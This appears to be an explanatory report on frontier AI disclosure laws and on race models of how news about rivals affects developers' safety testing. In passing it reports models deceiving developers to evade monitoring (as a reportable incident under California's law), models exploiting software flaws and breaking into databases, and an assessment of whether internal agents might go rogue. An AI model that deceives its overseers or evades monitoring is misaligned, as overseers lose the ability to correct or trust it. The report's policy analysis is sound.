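# What frontier AI laws make developers disclose, how precisely and when, and what rivals learn from it

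## The reporting rules and the worry about rivals

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to report on those models to a government office, the public, or both. California adopted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and the governors of New York and Illinois have since signed similar ones. The European Union's AI Act contains its own disclosure rules, and China has a different system of filings. Legislators wrote these rules for regulators and citizens, but competitors can also read the published reports. What a company believes about its competitors' progress may affect how long it tests a model before release.

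### What one company would have to report

Suppose that in December 2026 a company has finished training a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, but has not released it. The company earns more than $500 million a year and sells its products in Europe and America. Its engineers, who work in California, New York and Illinois, already use the model to write code. An outside lab has run some tests on it, but no customer has access.

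That last figure is the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. Legislators care about what the model can do, and compute is a rough stand-in for that. Compute is useful because a developer can count operations and can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the finished model will be able to do.

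California's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA). Our company is well over the threshold, and its revenue makes it a "large frontier developer", a class with heavier duties. But it doesn't yet owe the public a report on this model, because the report is due when the company deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Letting an outside lab evaluate it doesn't count. Until deployment it is an internal model, used only by the developer's own staff, and afterward it is a released model.

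The company does have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. (A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.) The summary is exempt from California's public records law. If the model deceives its developers to get around their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the company must report it to the same office within 15 days. The company must also publish a general document on its website about how it manages such risks, but that document describes procedures and need not mention the new model.

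New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers must therefore file before they train future models. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about its models. The state then publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company of this size.

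Illinois has copied the idea in its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains the same kind of statement and public list, and the same confidential summaries about internal use. The act adds a yearly audit by an outside party.

In Europe, the amount of compute used to train a model is enough by itself to trigger a reporting duty. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and the provider of such a model must notify the Commission. The invented model's training took twenty times that much, so the company must notify the Commission about it if it means to offer it in Europe. None of the three American states requires a notice about a particular model.

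Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes China's rules as a mix of algorithm registration, content moderation and security assessments for models that could mobilize public opinion. A model that the public cannot use would seem to fall outside most of these rules, however much computation was used to train it.

The US federal government does not currently require AI developers to disclose anything. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on them, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. The threshold for covered models does not depend on compute. Federal agencies are to set it through a classified process for measuring a model's skill at cyberattack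 and defense, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An outsider therefore has no good way to tell whether our company's model would qualify.

For now, a competitor can learn almost nothing about the unreleased model from the documents these laws make public. The informative documents are in government files. The competitor can read the company's general safety procedures, and from some point in 2027 it will find the company's name on lists in New York and Illinois, but it will learn nothing new from those lists.

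### Why governments want the reports

Governments want reports mostly because they would otherwise have to legislate with too little evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put the California law into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious harm. Models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. California chose to collect evidence first. Companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but they must disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get some power to check.

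California's legislature makes a similar case in the act's opening findings. The big developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The legislature also wanted public authorities to hear promptly about any dangerous capabilities. The need for prompt notice is the best argument for reports on internal models, because a company's staff may work with a system for months before anyone outside has tried it, and no customer could notice if something went wrong in that time.

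The findings give one more reason, which bears directly on rivals: "Greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust." New York's act contains the same sentence. The legislators evidently saw competition as a benefit, and it usually is when companies compete on price or quality. But AI developers can also compete by skipping tests, and the findings don't address that.

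### Four features to compare

The American laws share so much wording that their differences are easy to miss. Four features are enough to tell the regimes apart: what triggers a disclosure, when it is due, how detailed it must be and who receives it. These features also largely determine what a competitor can infer.

The trigger is whatever starts the duty to report. It can be a measured quantity passing a fixed value, such as 10^26 operations (a threshold trigger), a release, an accident, or a date, as with the summaries due every three months. A competitor who knows the trigger can work backward from the report to the event behind it. California's act arguably makes this easier, because it directs the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The classified federal test is the hardest for outsiders to verify.

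Timing is when a report is due. Development-time disclosure happens while a model is being planned, trained or used only inside the company, and deployment-time disclosure happens at release. A rival learns less from a report on release day than from the same report six months earlier, because it can try the released model itself. After an accident, California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

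A report's granularity is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, compute or risk. A competitor could do much more with a fine-grained figure such as "2.3 × 10^26 operations, finished on October 4" than with a coarse one such as "more than 10^26 operations". The state laws require fairly coarse reporting. California requires every frontier developer to publish items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses at release, but not a compute figure. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which are the disclosures most likely to reveal information about capability, but they may redact trade secrets.

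Disclosures may go to the regulator alone, the public, or both. The state laws divide them roughly by stage, with developers reporting what happens inside the company to the regulator and informing the public at release. This division looks sensible, provided the regulator's information stays confidential. The California office keeps each accident report out of public records but will write a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about them. Brookings put the number of companies under the California law at about five to eight, which limits how anonymous the yearly report can be.

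| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later | 10^26 operations |
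| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applicable since August 2, 2025 | 10^25 operations |
| China's filing and assessment rules | In force | Potential to sway public opinion |
| US federal bills | Pending | 10^26 operations in the main House bill |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state threshold of 10^26 mirrors the one in the 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The European threshold may change, since the Commission is reviewing it.

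New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment that gave it its present form on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois became the third state with such rules when its governor signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers' framework and audit duties there begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

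The bottom row of the table is the least settled, and it could change several of the others. The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a similar system at the federal level, with a public report at release, confidential summaries about internal use and a filing before development. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. If a bill like that passed, the three state rows might no longer apply. But Congress has been slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

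### Two opposed expectations

Suppose the company with the unreleased model has set aside three months for safety tests, then learns that a rival will release an equally good model in three weeks. The company's lead, meaning how far its best model is ahead of the rival's in time or capability, is tiny. It may now lose customers and investors with every further week of testing, so it will probably cut some of the tests. If it had heard only that the rival was training a large model, it might have kept to its plan. If companies behave this way, precise news of a close rival speeds up the race, and there is a case for making reports vague or delaying them.

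But suppose the rival is a year behind and the company doesn't know it. Its executives have only rumors and job advertisements to go on, so they assume the worst and cut the tests to beat a competitor who was never close. With an exact report, they would have kept the tests. Ignorance can also do harm when two companies would both prefer to go slower. Each may be willing to hold back as long as the other does, but that is hard to keep up if it takes half a year to find out that the other has stopped.

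Formal models of technology races support both expectations. In some, developers cut back on safety when they learn that a rival is close, and in others, slow or hidden information makes restraint harder to sustain. These results are compatible because the effect of a report depends a good deal on what the reader believed before. The same report may alarm a reader who thought the rival was far behind and calm one who thought it was about to win.

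As a compromise, most of the laws let companies report to the public in broad terms, late, or only once they cross a threshold, and reserve the more sensitive reports for the regulator. It is unclear whether this withholds information that would intensify competition or mostly withholds information that would have let competitors slow down.

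## What race models say about knowing a rival's position

The mathematical argument for keeping rivals uninformed is older than any of the disclosure laws. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI and concluded that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Its conclusion depends on strong assumptions, and a later model drops one of them.

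### A race without luck

In the model, several teams compete to build the AI first. Each starts with a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

After that, only the winner's safety matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team, including the winner.

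The model's last parameter is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who builds the AI, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can achieve by cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point seldom changes the winner. If they range from 0 to 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes every precaution.

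Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level. A team that reduces its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. But the reduction also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The teams choose the safety level at which these two effects balance, which is µ ÷ (enmity × n), or 1 if that is above 1.

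If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its own capability divided by (1 + enmity), again up to a limit of 1.

If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second-placed team divided by enmity, up to a limit of 1.

An example with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4 shows why. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, which would give the laggard nearly a 60% chance of a success worth 1. Staying behind would give it only 0.2, the value it puts on a rival's success. The laggard would therefore overtake, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front. The leader can stop cutting at 0.5. The laggard would then have to go below 0.1 to win, which makes winning worth at most 0.1. Staying behind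 is also worth 0.1, because it gives the laggard a 50% chance of an outcome it values at 0.2.

The same calculation for three leads, all with an enmity of 0.8, looks like this:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff if it stays behind | Most the laggard can get by overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (small) | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 (medium) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
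| 0.9 (large) | 1 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the lead is large, the laggard would have to be so reckless to win that it prefers to let a careful leader win. When the lead is small, the leader still wins but gives up nearly all its precautions. A company is in roughly this second position if it learns that its rival is three weeks away from an equally good model.

### Is it better not to know?

Those are risks for a known lead. To compare the three states of knowledge, one has to average over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for this, and for two teams they produce the following chances of disaster:

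| Enmity | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that this was close to reality, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. But a company with a finished model and test results knows its own capability, and no disclosure law can change that. The last two columns are therefore the relevant comparison for disclosure.

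There, publicity increases the danger in three rows, doesn't change it in one and reduces it in the row with moderate enmity and a narrow range of capability. The paper's abstract says without qualification that more information means more danger, but its text notes this exception.

Publicity usually makes the race more dangerous because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams gamble, so the winner can be dangerous only if both teams are weak. When they know each other's capability, the winner can be dangerous if the two are close, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ.

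Extra competitors make the public case worse for the same reason. The best team's average lead over the second best falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five, which is the low estimate of how many companies California's law covers.

### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins, so a hair's breadth of advantage is worth any amount of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the setup but let the weaker side win sometimes. Their article, which is in the 2024 volume of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and advanced AI is one of their examples. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' scores (capability minus safety, as before), the first side wins with probability

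exp(m·k₁) ÷ [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose two rivals are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. At a decisiveness of 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52%, which is hardly worth the risk. At 6 it rises to 65%, and at 20 to 88%. As m grows without limit, the chance that the rival with the better score wins approaches 100%, and the model approaches the 2013 one.

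Public information now leads rivals to compete less and take more care if they learn they are far apart, but to cut their precautions sharply if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the race is safer when both sides know each other's capability if decisiveness is below about 6. Above that, it is safer when each side knows only its own. The warning from 2013 therefore holds in highly decisive races between bitter rivals, and can reverse elsewhere.

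Luck reduces the danger more when capabilities are public than when they are private. In a close public race, a developer sacrifices safety only because a small edge greatly raises its chance of winning. If the edge helps little, both sides quickly become careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak developers who sacrifice safety because they suspect they are behind, and they become careful much more slowly as decisiveness falls. Some of them are too far behind for the risk to help, but they don't know it.

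The crossing point at 6 doesn't show how much publicity changes the risk on either side of it. With the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas, which describe infinite decisiveness, put the chance of disaster at about 49.5% whether or not the rivals know each other's capability, so publicity adds almost no risk at that extreme. Where capability varies widely, as in the table's third row, publicity nearly triples the risk.

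Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high decisiveness with its final stages or with new versions of an existing technology. By that test, the frontier AI race looks fairly decisive, since companies mostly build improved versions of models that already work.

Enmity is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states wouldn't cut many corners to win a race for the next fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because they would lose little by coming second. A company that sees its next model as one release among many is in a similar position. In the 2013 race model, at an enmity of 0.2, a leader with a lead of only 0.1 still has a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.125 in the worked example. But a company that expects the next model to put its owner permanently ahead has a high enmity, and it would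 be much more dangerous for that company to learn that a rival is close. Executives' beliefs about the prize may therefore matter as much as the information in a competitor's report.

Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. But in AI, the company that comes second usually releases its system too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk of disaster, the overall risk rises whatever the rivals know, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

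### Four historical races

To illustrate the argument, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by how close the rivals were and what they knew.

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |

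Of the historical races, the missile race is the most useful for thinking about disclosure. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. A credible report of the real Soviet number might have prevented much of the buildup.

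In the space race, by contrast, accurate public news of a close rival set off the rush. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then revived it, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later.

These cases fit the model only loosely. Building more missiles differs from testing them less, and Khrushchev's rivals acted on a false belief, whereas developers in the model are uncertain. South Africa wasn't racing anyone in particular, and it hid its program mostly from superpowers that wanted to stop it. The cases show that both effects are plausible, but four hand-picked examples can't establish which is more common.

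However, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap between the players lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

The two main models also leave out time. Each developer chooses once, so none can watch what a rival does and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) criticizes the 2013 model for this, and newer work such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before a developer's internal capabilities become visible.

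### Effort in ordinary contests

Economists studied how competitors respond to each other's progress long before anyone applied the question to AI safety. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which progress depends partly on luck and each competitor can respond as the race unfolds. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows, with effort peaking when they are level. A follower that falls well behind reduces its effort.

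Effort in this model means spending on the race, and firms make no choice about safety. But if a developer can speed up partly by testing less, the result is consistent with what the AI models find when positions are public. The result doesn't hold in every race model. In a 2004 model by the economist Hörner, firms try hardest when they are far ahead and want to secure the lead, or when they are far enough behind to fear that the rival will pull away.

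In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir asked what the organizer of an innovation contest should tell the contestants. Their contest has two competitors and two stages, and nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. News that one competitor has finished it therefore discourages the other, who now has less chance of winning the prize, but also shows that the stage is possible.

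They compared a live leaderboard with complete silence until someone finishes, giving each design the same expected prize budget and setting the leaderboard's final prize high enough to keep a laggard in the contest. Contestants who had made no progress kept trying for longer under silence. On a leaderboard, each of them could see that the other had failed as well, so both lost faith in the project sooner. Silence made it more likely that somebody would eventually succeed, but when somebody did, success came sooner with the leaderboard. (They also examine announcements held back until a set date, a kind of partial feedback.)

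The organizer of such a contest wants as much effort as possible, but a regulator worried about AI safety may want less. For that regulator, discouraging the laggard is useful. A company that knows it can't catch up may stop racing, while one that doesn't know may keep going and cut its tests in the hope of catching up. Proof that something is possible can have the opposite effect, by drawing companies into a race they had thought hopeless.

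### People in a simulated race

In the models, developers calculate their interests exactly. There is little evidence on what people actually do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play companies in a technology race, two at a time. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and immediately earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

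A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the results they had predicted in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. It was 64% in the group with a 10% maximum risk, which they added later. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, didn't predict Unsafe play either.

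They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. In the statistical model they had specified beforehand, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Falling behind in a race may push people toward risk, but this experiment doesn't show it reliably, despite what the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in the fullest version of the analysis, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, it wasn't significant (p = 0.11). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, each step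 ahead instead raised the estimated odds by nearly a fifth.

It also can't show what secrecy would do, because in every treatment both players saw the rival's last move, accumulated risk and exact progress. The stakes were small, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. Testing the theory directly would require running the same race with the rival's position hidden in one group and visible in another.

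If companies resemble these players at all, though, they may react more to a rival's behavior than to its position in the race. A published account of a competitor's precautions could then slow or speed up the race more than a published capability score would.

Language models are not a good substitute for human players here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found no common policy and no common response to being ahead or behind. A smaller model, which they tested on its understanding of the game, could reconstruct the state of the race only 37% of the time.

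### Closeness, not capability

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a developer cuts its precautions when it learns that a rival is close, however capable the two are. When both capabilities are public, risk in the 2013 formula depends only on the lead and the enmity, so rivals with capabilities of 5.0 and 4.9 run the same risk as rivals with 0.3 and 0.2. A developer's own capability affects its choice only when it can't see its rival's, because its own is then its best clue to whether it is ahead.

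To learn how close the race is, a reader therefore needs both its rival's figure and its own, on the same scale. It would learn very little from a precise score on a test it has never run. But the company that sells the best model on the market would learn almost everything about how close the race is from a vague remark that some unreleased model is about as good as that one.

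## Why seeing a rival's actions late can make racing worse

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange at the start of their July 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, and ask why two companies that would both rather stop might carry on. Part of their answer is that each may find out too late what the other has done.

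In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. An article in Lawfare explains that none could be confident the others would follow. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that still no lab could risk slowing down alone.

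### The cost of stopping first

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

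If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will race. Suppose further development would raise a firm's profits by 5% a month, while the chance of disaster is 6% a month. Continuing isn't worth the risk, even if the rival has stopped. So if one firm stops, the other will see this and stop too. Both firms know this, so neither goes past this point. The same is true with more than two firms.

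Now suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped developing. The detection lag is the time between a developer's action and the moment its rival can observe it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this lag is random and averages 1/ω, so a higher ω (omega) means a shorter average lag. A firm that stops first falls behind during the lag, and its rival may still cause a disaster. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

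In their main example, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. If the unit is a year, racing forever is worth 1.18 years of current profits to each firm, and stopping together is worth 10. Their formula for the value of stopping first gives these results:

| Average detection lag | Chance that the news arrives before a disaster | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|---|
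| 15 | 6% | 1.18 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 8.9 |

When the average lag in seeing a rival's actions is above 15, stopping first is worth less to a firm than racing. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop, so a long lag makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

A lag of 15 is very long here. The news then arrives before the disaster only one time in 16, and a firm is only just unwilling to take the gamble, because a safe future is worth so much more than the race. But the tolerable lag falls to 2.3 if the danger is milder (a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1) and the firms are less patient (a discount rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1).

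Even when news is fast, each firm would like to stop second, because the firm that holds out gets a small lead while the news is on its way. In the main example, that lead is worth about 7.5 times the average lag, but each firm loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both keep going. A firm that holds out for much longer than one average lag therefore loses more than it can gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. If news is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, and the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average lag (order 1/ω).

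### Doubts about the rival

In the cases so far, each firm knows its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also look at firms that suspect their rival will never stop. Firms that are willing to stop then have two ways to do so, and faster news helps one but hurts the other.

If one firm stops first and hopes that its rival follows, faster news of each other's actions helps, because a willing rival follows sooner. But faster news makes it harder for both firms to stop on the same date without waiting for news, because each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped. That wait is long and dangerous when news is slow, but short and less risky when news is fast, so faster news makes waiting more tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

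In the main example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average lag is longer than about 2.3, willing firms can stop together at the start. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, they can't, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first is worthwhile, and racing with certainty is no longer an equilibrium. A disclosure rule that cut the lag from 3 to 1 would therefore do harm, and firms would sometimes stop again only if the lag fell below 0.56.

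The reversal should matter little to a regulator in the main example. It occurs only if each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Both firms are then willing less than 2% of the time, so disaster is nearly certain under any reporting rule. The reversal matters much more in the milder case, with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, where the range is 57% to 70%. Fudenberg and Koh conclude in their August revision of *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection alone need not solve the coordination problem.

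### Keeping pace with safety work

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means letting AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. The heads of several other American AI companies soon backed the idea. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which studies when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government making them.

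Here two firms can race, slow down, pause and resume. Safety work advances at a constant fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. A hazard arises only when the best technology goes beyond what safety work can handle.

When the firms see each other's capability immediately, they race if the hazard is low. At an intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a high hazard, pacing is still an equilibrium but nonstop racing isn't. Pacing can hurt the leading firm, which may have to wait for its rival to catch up before the two go on together.

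In the version that matters most for disclosure, capability stays hidden inside the company for a fixed lag, L, until deployment. A firm that stops pacing can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g) × L. It keeps that lead even after its rival notices and starts racing too.

For intermediate hazards, pacing can last only if L is no longer than some limit, L\*, which solves

B(L\*) = P(0).

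The right side, P(0), is a firm's payoff if both firms pace forever. Its profits grow slowly, but no disaster ends them. The left side, B(L), is a firm's payoff from cheating. During the lag, L, it sells better technology than its rival, which is still pacing. After that both firms race, and the cheater stays ahead permanently. The hazard reduces both parts of B, because racing takes the technology beyond what safety work can handle. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, and at L\* the two sides are equal.

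An invented example shows how this works. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at a rate α = 0.4 and its rival's progress lower them at a rate β = 0.2. Safety work advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), and the discount rate, r, is 0.3. Pacing is then worth

P(0) = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

times current profits. If the hazard is a constant h whenever the technology is ahead of safety work, cheating is worth

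B(L) = (1 − e^(−hL)) ÷ h + e^(−hL) ÷ (0.1 + h).

The first term covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers everything after. With a hazard of 0.15, cheating is worth 4.0 if the rival notices at once, 4.7 if it takes 2 units of time and 5.2 if it takes 4. It reaches 5 at a lag of about 3.1, which is therefore the longest lag at which pacing can last. Other hazards give very different limits:

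| Hazard (h) | Longest lag at which pacing can last (L\*) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | None: pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 or more | No limit |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the unit of time could be a month or a year. But they show that faster reporting matters only in a middle range of danger. Below that range, firms race even if they can see everything, and above it, the danger alone deters cheating. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

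### Position and conduct

In the static models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, telling developers more about each other's capability often raises the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, letting developers see each other's actions sooner makes restraint easier. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information.

In Armstrong's model, developers learn how capable a rival is when they make their only choice. They can't influence what the rival does next, so if they learn it is close, they can use that only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, is keeping pace or is racing, and they can respond. A firm that expects a response has a reason not to race. If pacing works, the reports of rivals' actions never contain a surprise, but they are still useful because they would show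 a firm breaking away.

Two rivals who are level in a race are in the most dangerous position possible in the static models, but in the pacing equilibrium they move forward together because each can see and respond to what the other does.

Real reports often mix the two kinds of information. A compute figure for one training run shows a developer's position, while a series of such figures also shows whether it is speeding up. But pacing requires little detail. In the intermediate range, a firm only needs to know whether its rival has broken away, because if it has, racing is the firm's best response however far the rival has secretly got. For firms that started level, a prompt yes or no from an inspector would be enough.

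A rule that withholds all information for six months and then publishes exact figures gets this backwards. It hides a breakaway during the months when a response would matter most, then shows everyone how close the race is. California's quarterly summaries on internal models don't reveal a breakaway to rivals either, because they go only to the state.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to let an outside evaluator track their internal progress. Their example is METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR has already had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside these companies might go rogue, not whether any of them was speeding up. METR published it on May 19,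 nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

### How far the assumptions hold

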